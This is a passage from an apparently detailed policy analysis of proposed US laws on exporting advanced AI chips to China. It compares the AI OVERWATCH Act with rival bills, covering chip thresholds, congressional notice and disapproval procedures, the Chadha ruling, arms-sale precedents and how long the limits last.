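- BIS may not issue a "general license", a standing permission that lets exporters ship without applying one by one. Without this clause, BIS could meet its duty to require a licence by granting one to everybody in advance.
- Every licence that BIS has already issued for sending covered chips to a country of concern, or to a company headquartered there, ends on the day the Act becomes law.
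- BIS must refuse new applications for covered chips, each within one business day, until 14 days after the Commerce Secretary gives Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The June text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the freeze could last as long as the Secretary takes to write it.

The termination clause would cancel whatever remained of the approvals for 879,868 chips that BIS granted between December 2025 and May 2026. It has no exception for signed contracts or chips in transit. The immediate loss might be modest, since Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by November. Chips already in China would stay there, but their owners would need a new licence to transfer them to another company in the country.

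### Buyers, headquarters and trusted companies

The Act applies to any buyer that is located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one. It therefore covers an American firm's data centre in Shanghai and the Malaysian subsidiary of a firm headquartered in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already applies the headquarters test. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this after exporters asked whether the test had outlasted the AI Diffusion Rule. Under the Act, the test would no longer depend on which parts of a partly abandoned regulation BIS was enforcing.

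The test still has a weakness because the Act does not define "headquartered" and has no criterion for who owns the buyer. If a company founded in China moved its headquarters and its parent company to Singapore, it would fall outside the definition, even if all its shareholders were Chinese.

The Act does use an ownership test elsewhere. It would let "trusted United States persons" send covered chips to most countries outside the arms-embargo group without the licences that BIS now requires, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips. To qualify, a company could be no more than 10 per cent ultimately owned by entities from countries of concern. It would also have to keep at least half of its covered computing power in the United States, screen its customers and guard against unauthorised remote access. Khawam expects the exemption to help large American cloud providers, such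 as Amazon and Microsoft, build data centres in allied countries. The Act would therefore loosen some controls while tightening those on China.

### Definitions frozen on a date

The Act gives TPP and performance density the meanings they have in 3A090 "as in effect on January 1, 2026", so BIS cannot change how they are calculated under the Act. Otherwise, BIS could weaken the Act's limits by, for example, counting each multiply-accumulate as one operation instead of two, which would halve every chip's TPP and lower the B200's from 36,000 to 18,000.

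The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often revises 3A090. In October 2023, a year after its first big set of chip controls, it replaced the entry's original test with the simpler paragraphs .a and .b. In January 2025, it added a note to 3A090.a (Federal Register, 2025). If a statute had cited 3A090 without a date, each change in the formula would have automatically applied to the statute.

The Act limits memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth but defines neither term. BIS defined both in its January rule, but that rule took effect two weeks after the Act's freeze date. The rule counts interconnect bandwidth in both directions, and a manufacturer that counted only one would get about half the figure. BIS would probably apply its own definition, but the Act does not require it to, and BIS could change that definition later.

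References to regulations can also go out of date. The exemption for trusted companies applies to licence requirements "under sections 742.6 and 744.23" of the export regulations. According to its May 2026 guidance, BIS moved the headquarters requirement for top chips from section 744.23 to section 742.6 in January 2025. If BIS moved a requirement to a third section, the exemption would stop covering it without any vote in Congress.

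The list of countries shows how quickly fixed wording can become outdated. Mast's bill of December 2025 named Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros", which made the restriction depend on who governed the country. The version the committee approved five weeks later did not name Venezuela. It let the Secretary of State add countries from group D:5, and the June text fixes that group's membership as of 1 January 2026. The Secretary cannot remove the five countries the Act names.

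### The RESTRICT Act

On the day Mast introduced his bill, Representative Gregory Meeks and 13 other Democrats introduced a simpler one, the *RESTRICT Act* (H.R. 6879; U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). It covers a single category of chips, and BIS must refuse every licence to send them to a country of concern. Congress plays no part in individual decisions.

| | AI OVERWATCH Act (June 2026 text) | RESTRICT Act |
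|---|---|---|
| Definition of a chip | Control numbers, similar products and numerical limits | Control numbers on 1 January 2025 and similar products |
| H20 | Licence possible after notice to Congress | Probably outside the Act |
| H200 and MI325X | Licence possible after notice to Congress | Denial |
| B200 | Denial | Denial |
| Countries of concern | Five named countries, and others in group D:5 if designated | All of group D:5, with Hong Kong and Macau |
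| Existing licences | Terminated | No provision |
| Earliest change to the definition | 24 months after the AI strategy | 24 months after the Act becomes law |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The RESTRICT Act is stricter on the H200 and covers more countries. It is probably weaker on the H20, because that chip was below the limits of 3A090 on 1 January 2025 and the bill has no test for bandwidth. BIS could still decide that the H20 is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to a listed chip, but the bill does not define how similar a chip has to be.

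New products raise the same difficulty. The bill covers a chip that has the relevant control number "on January 1, 2025", and a chip launched in 2027 had no number on that date. One could read the clause as covering any chip that would have had the number under the old rules. Otherwise, the bill covers a new chip only if it fits the wording about similar products. Both bills would become part of ECRA, which exempts BIS's decisions from most court review, so a company would have little chance of overturning BIS's decision about what counts as similar.

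The bill is much shorter than the AI OVERWATCH Act and easier to understand because it uses BIS's list as it stood on a single date. The AI OVERWATCH Act's numerical limits take more drafting, but a manufacturer can calculate in advance whether a new chip will reach them.

### Performance that the limits do not measure

A limit works only as long as it measures what makes a chip useful. When a chip runs a finished AI model, which is called inference, its speed often depends less on how fast it calculates than on how fast it fetches data from memory. The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H200's TPP but 83 per cent of its memory bandwidth, so it is much better at inference than its TPP suggests.

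The definition of a covered chip includes a bandwidth limit, but the definition of a restricted chip does not, which leaves a gap in the clause on new products. Suppose Nvidia launches a chip in 2027 with a TPP of 2,300, a die of 800 square millimetres and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second, the same as the B200's. Its density would be 2.9, so it would fall below all the limits based on TPP. Its bandwidth would make it a covered chip, which BIS could license after notice to Congress. A faster successor to the H20 would therefore escape the ban, even though the clause was meant to deal with products like the H20. Khawam writes that companies could not design future chips around the rules, which is true of a cut-down H200 but not of this chip.

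BIS's January rule is stricter than the Act on memory bandwidth, because a chip can qualify for case-by-case review only if its bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS also requires applicants to report a chip's memory capacity and power use, neither of which the Act limits.

The Act offers two remedies. Its phrase about "functionally equivalent" products can bring an unusual chip into the covered category, but not into the restricted category, which is defined only by numbers. BIS may also add new measures once the threshold lock ends, if the agencies on the Operating Committee for Export Policy approve by majority vote. Until then, BIS can neither tighten nor loosen the statutory definition. In practice this may not matter much to an administration that wants tighter controls, because BIS can still refuse an application for a covered chip and write stricter rules of its own under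 ECRA, but the gap does matter if the administration wants to allow sales.

### Many weaker chips in place of a strong one

The limits apply to each chip, but AI developers use chips in large clusters. A chip with a TPP just below 1,600 is under every TPP limit, whatever its density. Ten such chips have about as much computing power as one H200, and 23 have about as much as one B200.

The Act addresses this mainly through its bandwidth limits. Chips that work together on one model have to exchange data constantly, and a chip with an interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more is covered however slowly it calculates. Because the Act also sets a combined limit of 1,700 for memory and interconnect bandwidth, a chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,399 has only about 300 left for communicating with other chips, rather than the 1,099 that the interconnect limit alone would allow.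 A determined buyer could still build a cluster of such chips, but it would spend much of its time waiting for data and would need more electricity, space and cabling than a cluster of H200s with the same TPP.

Large numbers of legal chips are probably the bigger concern. The Act has no counterpart to the 50 per cent volume cap in BIS's January rule. Instead, BIS must tell Congress how many chips a licence covers and certify that the sale will not harm the American lead over the buyer's country in total computing power. Because each certificate covers one licence, a series of sales could each look harmless but together narrow the lead considerably, unless officials added up the earlier ones.

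### Rented chips abroad

The June text's licence requirement covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of chips. BIS has long held that renting out computing power is none of these, so a foreign data centre with no Chinese parent could rent out B200s to Chinese customers without breaking the Act. The Act's security standards for remote access apply only to American companies that want trusted status. Mast's original bill directed the executive to set goals for "physical and remote access", but the June text calls only for an assessment of the effect of "access".

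BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 partly closed this gap. Its threshold is 12 million TPP, so a data centre can rent Chinese companies up to 333 B200s without a licence.

The final defense bill addresses the same problem by requiring the Commerce Department to control remote access to AI chips through licensing, according to *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Faisal attributes the provision to Senator Dave McCormick's support. Neither account gives a threshold. A low threshold would cover small rentals that the BIS rule allows, but ordinary cloud companies would have to file many more licence applications. BIS can change its own threshold or withdraw its rule. If Congress writes the threshold into the statute, BIS will be able to set a stricter limit under its general powers but not a looser one.

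## How Congress takes part in licensing decisions

The AI OVERWATCH Act bans exports of restricted chips, so Congress has no licence applications for them to review. For covered chips such as the H200, two congressional committees see the application before BIS grants a licence. The value of seeing it depends on what the committees can already find out and what Congress can do before BIS issues the licence.

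### What Congress can already do

Under ECRA, Congress receives information about export controls but does not vote on licences. The president must report to Congress on the export control system every year. BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential, but must provide them if the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction asks. The full committee can then publish confidential material if it decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest.

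An August 2025 law added a yearly report on applications to export to companies on two BIS blacklists. The report will probably contain little about the H200, since the January 2026 rule already bars companies on certain BIS blacklists from receiving the chip.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee used these powers to obtain the licence records it published on 19 November. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls them the most detailed public disclosure in the history of ECRA. They include approvals and requests by Nvidia to sell through intermediaries that the committee regards as possible smuggling fronts. The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

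The last of those approvals came in May, six months before the public learned of it. The committee could have asked sooner, but ECRA does not generally require BIS to tell Congress when it receives an application involving a Chinese buyer, so a chair has to know when to ask.

Committees can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang appeared before Congress in early December and denied sharing sensitive information, and that lawmakers' scrutiny of the Megaspeed affair gave momentum to the defense bill's chip provisions. Such hearings can help change the law, but they do not stop a licence. If an official defies a subpoena, the committee usually has to either rely on the Justice Department to prosecute or go through a slow lawsuit.

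### The notice and its certifications

For covered chips, the June text of the U.S. House of Representatives would replace requests after the event with automatic notice beforehand. At least 30 days before approving a licence, BIS must send the application and the proposed licence to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. The file has to name the buyer, the number of chips, their technical parameters and every licence condition. BIS must also certify four things:

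- "Verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" ensure that the buyer has not supported the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, does not do so now and will not in future, even indirectly.
- The sale will not harm the American defence industry or the supply of chips and their main components to American customers.
- The sale will not harm the American lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power.
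- The sale will not harm national security.

BIS must attach the analysis behind each certification. For the first certification, it must also state that the US government has no information pointing to such support. If the buyer's country legally requires companies to help its security services, as China does, BIS must explain how the licence conditions address that requirement. A separate technical assessment covers the sale's effect on American leadership in AI models, cloud services and chips. The Director of National Intelligence can add a different view.

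Khawam values notice partly because it makes decisions public, so journalists and campaigners can respond. That works for arms sales, since the Pentagon announces most large government-to-government deals online when it notifies Congress. The June text includes no similar announcement for chips. A joint resolution against a sale could name the buyer and the quantity, but no other licensing information. Unless a member introduced such a resolution or a committee voted to publish the file, the public might never hear of the licence.

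### The House, Senate and final versions

In the House text, BIS may not issue the licence for 30 days, and may not issue it at all if Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval in that time. S. 4456, as Banks introduced it in the Senate, requires the same certifications and wait but has no disapproval clause. The Senate version's procedure resembles the notice that ECRA already requires for certain exports to state sponsors of terrorism.

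The difference is smaller than it looks because Congress can pass a law against a particular sale, including by joint resolution, even if no earlier statute provides for it. The House clause mainly specifies in advance how such a resolution would affect the licence.

A fast-track procedure would have mattered more. Under the law on arms sales, a senator can move to take a resolution away from a committee that has held it for ten days, and opponents cannot block a vote by prolonging the debate. The June text has no such procedure for chips. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee could decline to act on a resolution, and on the floor its supporters might need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. In the House, the majority's leaders could decline to schedule it.

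The defense bill of 8 December is a compromise between the bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) reported in June and the one the House passed in July. It cuts the notice to 15 days, according to 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, so the 30 days in Faisal's account, which predates the text, is out of date. The bill also adopts the 50 per cent volume cap from BIS's January rule. The June text did not include this cap. That fits the direction of the Senate's work over the summer. In July, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) presented the Act as codifying the administration's own H200 rule.

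Published accounts don't make clear whether the final bill keeps the resolution clause. 부산일보 reports that the Commerce Department must send Congress the application and the proposed licence, but doesn't mention a joint resolution or certifications. Shepardson and Freifeld say only that the bill would "give Congress power over advanced chip exports". Neither account mentions fast-track votes. With only 15 days, though, the clause would have little effect unless the president agreed with Congress, as a worked example shows.

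### One H200 licence, day by day

Suppose BIS wants to approve the export of 50,000 H200 chips to a Chinese cloud company under the June text. The committees receive the file on a Monday, outside the summer months, and Congress acts unusually fast.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | The committees receive the application, the proposed licence and the certifications |
| 3 (Thursday) | A member introduces a joint resolution naming the buyer and the quantity |
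| 10 (Thursday) | The House passes it |
| 15 (Tuesday) | The Senate passes it |
| 16 (Wednesday) | The president receives it |
| 28 (Monday) | The president's time to sign or veto runs out |
| 30 (Wednesday) | BIS may issue the licence, unless the resolution has become law |

The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the resolution. If the president signs it, BIS cannot issue the licence. If the president does nothing and Congress is in session, the resolution becomes law without a signature.

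But BIS answers to the president, who presumably wants the sale to go ahead and so has a strong reason to wait until day 28 to veto. Congress would have the rest of that day and the next to override the veto, which takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes.

With a delay of two days, the president would not even need to veto the resolution. If it arrived on day 18, the president's ten days to act on it would last until day 30, and only a resolution enacted before then counts under the clause. Congress could still pass a later law revoking the licence, but any chips already in China would stay there.

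The clause works even less well in summer. For files that BIS submits between 10 July and 7 September, the June text extends the wait from 30 days to 60, presumably because Congress is away for much of that time. The extension applies to BIS's approval but not to the deadline for the resolution, which looks like a drafting mistake. If BIS sent a file on 1 August, it would have to wait until 30 September, but Congress would have to enact its resolution before 31 August, during the usual recess. The committees could use the extra month only to study the sale and argue with BIS.

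If the same clause applied to a 15-day window that opened on a Monday, both chambers would have to pass the resolution by Wednesday, day 2, for the president's ten days to end before the deadline. Even then, Congress would have almost no time for an override. A 15-day notice can still give the committees a useful warning, but only a president who opposed the sale would let a resolution stop it in time, and that president could instead tell BIS to refuse the licence.

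### Why a committee cannot veto a licence

Congress used to have an easier way to overrule the executive, called the legislative veto. A statute would give officials a power and let one chamber, both chambers or sometimes a single committee cancel their use of it without the president's involvement.

The Supreme Court ended this in INS v. Chadha (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge had suspended his deportation. The House reversed that decision by passing a resolution on its own, as immigration law then allowed. The Court ruled 7–2 that the House could not do so. The majority reasoned that the resolution changed Chadha's legal rights and was therefore legislation, which the Constitution requires both chambers to pass in the same form and present to the president. Two weeks later, the Court upheld rulings against vetoes of agency regulations, including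 one that required the votes of both chambers.

An export licence is also a legal permission, so allowing the House Foreign Affairs Committee to cancel one by a vote would raise the same constitutional problem as in Chadha. The notice period avoids this problem because Congress may require an agency to report a decision and wait before carrying it out. A joint resolution also avoids it because the resolution goes to the president for signature or veto. Khawam notes that no court has struck down the similar procedure for arms sales.

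That procedure had to change after Chadha. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 originally let Congress stop a sale by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and which does not go to the president for signature. In 1986 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Stopping a sale the president is determined to make has since required, in effect, two-thirds of each chamber instead of a simple majority.

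### The record on arms sales

Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act is the model for the chip procedure. The executive must notify Congress 30 days before it approves a major sale, or 15 days before if the buyer is a NATO member or one of some other allies. By Khawam's count, members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval, and none has blocked a sale.

Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, when both chambers passed a resolution rejecting a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. Ronald Reagan vetoed it, and the Senate voted 66–34 to override, one vote short. Reagan had removed the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, from the package before that vote, so Saudi Arabia did not get Stingers in that deal even though the override failed.

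In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency over Iran, which allowed it to skip the waiting period for 22 arms deals, worth about $8 billion, with Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Congress passed three resolutions against the deals, and Trump vetoed all three. The Senate's votes to override were 45–40, 45–39 and 46–41, well short of the two-thirds needed.

The June text has no emergency exception for covered chips, so a president could not use this route. But the 2019 votes give reason to doubt that Congress could stop a chip sale by resolution. Those sales went ahead even though both chambers opposed them and the president had angered members by bypassing Congress.

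The procedure may affect sales even though 300 attempts to use it have failed. The count covers only disputes that led someone to introduce a resolution, so it omits sales that the executive dropped, delayed or reduced because it expected Congress to object. A sale that nobody formally proposes usually leaves little public record.

### Informal holds

Those unrecorded cases are central to Khawam's argument. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, regards the formal 30 days as a backstop, too short for members to judge a complicated deal, and thinks the useful work happens earlier. Since 1976 the State Department has told the committees about planned sales in confidence before sending the formal notice. Under the current system, called tiered review, the committees typically get 20 to 40 days. Their staff use that time to ask for classified briefings, look into who will use the weapons and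 raise objections.

The chair or the senior minority member of a committee can then place a "hold" on the sale. A hold has no legal force, and after Chadha Congress probably could not give it any. But the State Department "generally will not formally notify" a sale under a hold, according to a 2020 inspector general's report that Khawam quotes. The department and the committee negotiate instead.

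The executive accepts this because doing so avoids public disputes that could damage relations with the buyer's government. It also fears that Congress will otherwise limit its freedom by statute. After the 2019 emergency, members of both parties threatened to abolish the emergency exception. Members of Congress get a say without having to win a vote on each sale.

In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored a hold by Gregory Meeks, who later introduced the RESTRICT Act, and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. The committee's only remedy was a joint resolution. This episode is more relevant to chips than the 2019 emergency because the administration followed the statute and disregarded only the custom of honouring holds. The June text would not prevent an administration from doing the same with chip licences.

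Khawam doubts that a similar custom will develop for chips while the administration opposes the policy behind the Act. Without such a custom, he warns, members would have to either let through sales they had not had time to examine or try to block them on incomplete information.

There are some reasons to be more hopeful. The House Foreign Affairs Committee already handles holds on arms sales, although the Senate Banking Committee would be new to the work. The certifications would also give the committees analysis that they might otherwise spend weeks requesting. Chipmakers may want an informal stage too. Nvidia would rather learn in advance that a committee objects to a customer than reserve factory capacity for an order that becomes a scandal.

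The executive has less incentive to cooperate with Congress on chip sales than on arms sales. When the State Department delays an arms sale, it is often trying to spare a friendly government embarrassment in Congress. A Chinese internet company is a less sympathetic buyer, and the administration has used chip sales as a bargaining tool with Beijing, which makes it awkward to give a committee chair a say over the timing. The threat of tougher legislation should have some influence, since Congress wrote the chip provisions largely in response to the H200 decision. But an administration that has just lost the fight over those provisions may see less reason to cooperate.

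An informal stage therefore seems unlikely in the first years and more likely under a later president who accepts the limits. The 15-day notice in the final bill makes an informal stage more necessary, because committee staff with no prior information will barely have time to read a technical file and arrange a classified briefing.

### How far the certifications bind

Congress needs large majorities to stop a licence by vote, but under the June text BIS cannot lawfully issue one until it has sent the certifications. An official who is unwilling to sign can therefore hold up the sale without any member of Congress acting.

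Four of the buyers in licences that BIS has already approved, including Tencent, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The list includes companies that the Pentagon believes contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Under the June text, BIS would have had to certify that the US government had no information indicating that these buyers supported the Chinese military, directly or indirectly. It is hard to see how BIS could certify that for a company that another department has publicly listed.

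Inquisitr notes that some of the buyers were not on the list when BIS cleared their licences, but the Pentagon had listed Tencent in January 2025. Chips for Tencent make up about 17 per cent of the total BIS approved. On a plain reading, BIS could not have given the first certification for the sale to Tencent.

BIS could read the certification more loosely by arguing that the Pentagon's definition is so broad that being on the list does not amount to information about actual support. It would have some grounds for a looser reading, because a strict one would rule out nearly every sale to China. No official can know that a company will never help the Chinese state, even indirectly, and Chinese law can compel it to do so. But a loose reading would allow any sale that the administration wanted.

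BIS would choose between these readings, and ECRA excludes most court review of that choice. The June text makes a careless choice riskier because BIS has to show its analysis, the other export control agencies take part, and an intelligence chief who disagrees can record the objection in writing. A future committee could also call the officials who signed to explain their decision. But all of these officials work for the president, and the coordination requirement does not clearly give any of the other agencies a veto.

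The certifications would probably stop more sales than the resolution clause. They would have the most effect on doubtful applications that no senior official cares much about, and the least on sales the president has personally promised. The 50 per cent cap in the final bill is cruder, but it leaves less to officials' judgement because BIS can check it against sales figures.

### Requiring Congress's approval

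All these difficulties arise because the licence goes ahead if Congress does nothing. H.R. 5022, which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced in August 2025, would reverse that default. A company could export an advanced AI chip to China only if the Commerce Department approved the sale after a security review and Congress then passed a joint resolution allowing that specific shipment, according to the summary on congress.wiki. The bill has exceptions for humanitarian uses, American embassies and consulates, and chips returned to their owners after repair. It would expire after three years.

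This design has no problem with Chadha, because the resolution of approval goes to the president like any other law. The change of default has a dramatic effect on the number of opponents it takes to stop a sale that the president wants:

| Bill | If Congress does nothing | Opposition needed to stop the sale |
|---|---|---|
| June House text | BIS may issue the licence after 30 days | Two-thirds of both chambers, before day 30 |
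| S. 4456 as introduced | BIS may issue the licence after 30 days | Two-thirds of both chambers, through an ordinary law |
| H.R. 5022 | The chips may not leave | A majority of either chamber, or 41 senators who refuse to end debate |

Under H.R. 5022, leaders of either chamber could also stop a sale by never scheduling a vote. Supporters would have to build a majority and defend the sale in public.

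Congress has made this kind of arrangement work for rare and important decisions. For example, American nuclear trade with India could begin only after Congress passed a law in 2008 approving the two countries' agreement. Chip licences are much more frequent. Under this arrangement, the ten or so Chinese companies cleared to buy the H200 by May 2026 would have needed about ten laws in under six months, and more if each company received several shipments. In 2023 and 2024, Congress passed fewer than 300 laws on all subjects combined.

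H.R. 5022 would therefore work much like a ban. The two are also legally close, because Congress can pass a law making an exception to any ban it has written. In practice, they differ because the bill sets out the steps for a company to seek an exception, beginning with the security review.

The AI OVERWATCH Act leaves approval of chip sales to BIS, but some opponents attacked it as if it gave Congress that power. Khawam recounts that shortly before the committee vote in January, around a dozen conservative influencers posted similar criticisms of the bill, and that several claimed it would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" chip sales to China. No member of Congress could do that under H.R. 5022 either, because a sale would need both the Commerce Department's consent and a resolution from Congress.

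## What a ban of fixed length does

News reports describe the defense bill's limit on Blackwell sales as a two-year or 18-month ban. The bills behind those reports use two different kinds of time limit, a sunset and a threshold lock. With a sunset, a provision expires on a set date unless Congress renews it. When a threshold lock expires, the ban stays in force, but the executive may change the technical limits.

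Suppose a law forbids BIS to license B200 exports to China and sets a period of 24 months, and the government takes no further action. If the period is a sunset, BIS's duty to refuse licenses ends after 24 months. Under a threshold lock, BIS must keep refusing them indefinitely unless it goes through the steps for raising the limit.

The ban's expiry would not by itself let Nvidia ship B200s to China, because BIS's own presumption of denial would still apply. But BIS can change that policy by rule, so once the ban expired, sales would depend on what the president wanted.

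### The bills and their clocks

The SAFE Chips Act comes closest to a ban of fixed length. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed it to stop the administration from easing the rules for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For 30 months, the Commerce Department would have to refuse licences for AI chips more powerful than those it already allowed, according to TechInformed. After that, officials could loosen the rules if they briefed Congress at least a month before a change took effect. The Lobby News lists a Senate bill that fits this description, S. 3374, dated 4 December 2025, with no recorded vote. Later that month Trump approved H200 sales to China, which a freeze at the early-December level would have blocked.

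The June 2026 text of the AI OVERWATCH Act contains a threshold lock, which applies only to the technical limits and lasts 24 months from when the Commerce Secretary delivers a national AI strategy to Congress. BIS must refuse licences for restricted chips from the day the Act becomes law, and no clause ends that duty. S. 4456, the U.S. Senate version, has the same arrangement.

In July, *Tech* (2026), a news item on the website of Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that the Senate's draft of the defense bill would shorten the ban on Blackwell-class chips "from two years to 18 months". But S. 4456 had no two-year ban, so the journalists were probably describing the 24-month lock.

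If so, the 18 months in the final bill are probably a lock too. The wording of Banks's own press releases changed in a way that fits. In July, Senator Jim Banks's office, in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), described a prohibition that the bill "extends" for 18 months. The December release, which WBIW printed, has "at least 18 months", an odd way to describe a ban that stops on a set date but a natural one for a ban that officials may start to loosen after that date. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency on the final text, describes a duty to refuse every licence for the most advanced chips and mentions no time limit. (It also names Belarus among the countries of concern, which the June text left to the Secretary of State to designate.)

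None of this is conclusive, because "extends it for at least 18 months" could also describe a sunset that Congress expects to renew. These accounts also do not give the period's start date. The period could run from enactment or, as in the June text, from delivery of the strategy, and that choice could matter more than the six months the Senate cut from it.

### The strategy that starts the clock

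The strategy's full name in the June text is the American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy. The Commerce Secretary writes it with the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and State and the White House science office, in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence. It must include a plan for winning the AI race, recommended policy changes and an assessment of how chip sales would affect the armed forces and intelligence services of countries of concern.

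It also has to address Sacks's argument that sales would keep Chinese companies from learning to do without American chips. The U.S. House text requires officials to determine whether China would "cease or reduce" its efforts to make its own chips if its companies could buy American ones. Officials must also estimate, as far as they can, what AI China could build with only its own chips and manufacturing equipment.

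The freeze on licences for covered chips, such as the H200, ends 14 days after delivery. BIS can change the technical limits for covered and restricted chips starting 24 months after delivery.

Since the text sets no deadline, the executive has some control over both dates. The Secretary could deliver a thin document within weeks, because Congress has no power to reject one it finds inadequate. The Secretary could also plausibly justify a long delay, because the strategy must cover Chinese chip production in fiscal 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027.

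A president who wants to sell chips has a reason to finish the strategy quickly, because delay keeps the H200 out of China and postpones the day when BIS can raise the limits. The drafters presumably left out a deadline because they expected this incentive to be enough. The arrangement is weaker against a president who does not want to sell, or who would like to refuse sales without being blamed in Beijing. That president could keep the freeze in place by leaving the strategy unfinished. A successor who took office in January 2029 and found no strategy on file could not change the limits until January 2031 at the earliest.

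Even if the Secretary delivered the strategy promptly, sales would take time to resume. If the Act became law on 22 December 2026 and the strategy came 90 days later, on 22 March 2027, the freeze would end on 5 April. BIS could then accept an application, but it would have to give the committees 30 days' notice, so the first H200 licence could not come before 5 May. With the 15-day notice in the final bill, the earliest date would be 20 April. Banks's summary of the final bill still includes the strategy, with "Super Intelligence" in its name, but does not mention the freeze.

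### Changing the limits after the lock

Once the 24 months are over, BIS can change the June text's limits by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, on these conditions:

- The change has no adverse impact on national security.
- At least 30 days before it takes effect, the Commerce Secretary consults the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee about it.
- By the same deadline, the Secretary updates the strategy with the other export control agencies and the Director of National Intelligence, and sends it to the committees.
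- The Operating Committee for Export Policy approves the change by majority vote.

The vote is probably the hardest of these conditions to meet if officials disagree. The committee's voting members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, so Commerce would need two of the other three. But a president who cares about the outcome can tell all four how to vote. The Secretary has to consult the congressional committees but does not need their agreement. The text does not specify which official judges the effect on national security, and courts could hardly review that judgement under ECRA.

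There is also no cap on the size of a change. To allow sales of the B200, BIS would have to raise the limits on both processing performance and performance density. To allow sales of a newer chip, it would also have to raise the lower limits that apply to products launched after 1 January 2026. BIS probably could not move that date, since a date is not a "technical parameter", but it could set the limits so high that no chip reached them. The ban would then stay in the US Code but have no effect.

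A threshold lock delays the executive's power to lift the ban and requires a set procedure for using it. For supporters of the ban, its main advantage over a sunset is that officials must take visible steps, under their own names, before the ban changes.

### Which president decides

Presidents have signed recent defense bills in the second half of December, so 22 December 2026 is a reasonable date for a worked example. Trump's term ends at noon on 20 January 2029, and the Constitution does not let him run again.

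| Terms | Period starts | Period ends | Who is president then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months from enactment | 22 December 2026 | 22 June 2028 | Trump, with about seven months left |
| 18 months from a strategy delivered after 90 days | 22 March 2027 | 22 September 2028 | Trump, with about four months left |
| 24 months from a strategy delivered on the day of enactment | 22 December 2026 | 22 December 2028 | Trump, with 29 days left |
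| 24 months from a strategy delivered after 90 days | 22 March 2027 | 22 March 2029 | The next president |
| 30 months from enactment (the SAFE Chips Act's period) | 22 December 2026 | 22 June 2029 | The next president |

Under the June text, Trump could change the limits only if the Secretary delivered the strategy by 20 January 2027, within about four weeks of enactment. Even then, BIS would have to consult the committees before the lock ended. If it waited until 22 December 2028 to start, the 30 days would end on 21 January 2029, one day into the next presidency. Khawam, writing about the January 2026 version, expected the freeze and the lock together to "run out the clock" on most of Trump's second term. On these dates, they would probably last for all of it.

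Cutting the period to 18 months gives the decision back to Trump if the clock starts at enactment. If it starts when the Secretary delivers the strategy, the Secretary must do so by 20 July 2027 for Trump to have a chance to act. The cut is a real concession to the White House, though it may not have looked like one in July, when it seemed to be only a six-month change.

An end date in the summer or autumn of 2028 would also fall during a presidential election campaign. Trump would not be a candidate, but the Republican nominee would have to defend or disown any decision to sell Blackwell chips to China. A date just after the election would free the outgoing president from that pressure. A date in mid-2029 would leave the decision to a new president who might not yet have filled the senior posts at the Commerce Department.

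Chip controls have a much better chance of passing as part of the annual defense bill than alone, and Congress usually finishes that bill in December. If the final text contains a sunset on 22 June 2028, supporters would have to put a renewal into the December 2027 bill, only a year after the first vote, or accept a gap of about six months until the December 2028 bill. A sunset in December would avoid this problem. The timing matters less with a threshold lock, because the limits stay in place while Congress debates.

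### Nvidia's roadmap and a limit that stands still

Nvidia publishes a schedule of future chips so that customers can plan their data centres. The March 2025 version puts the Rubin family, which follows Blackwell, in the second half of 2026, Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027 and the Feynman family in 2028. Nvidia gave speeds for whole racks. Dividing these by the number of chip packages in a rack gives about 16,700 trillion 8-bit operations per second for Rubin and 34,700 trillion for Rubin Ultra. Multiplying those results by 8 gives the TPP.

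| Chip | Launch | TPP | Multiple of the H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 2024 | 15,832 | 1 |
| B200 | Late 2024 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | about 133,000 | 8.4 |
| Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 | about 278,000 | 17.5 |
| Feynman | 2028 | No figure in the 2025 roadmap | |

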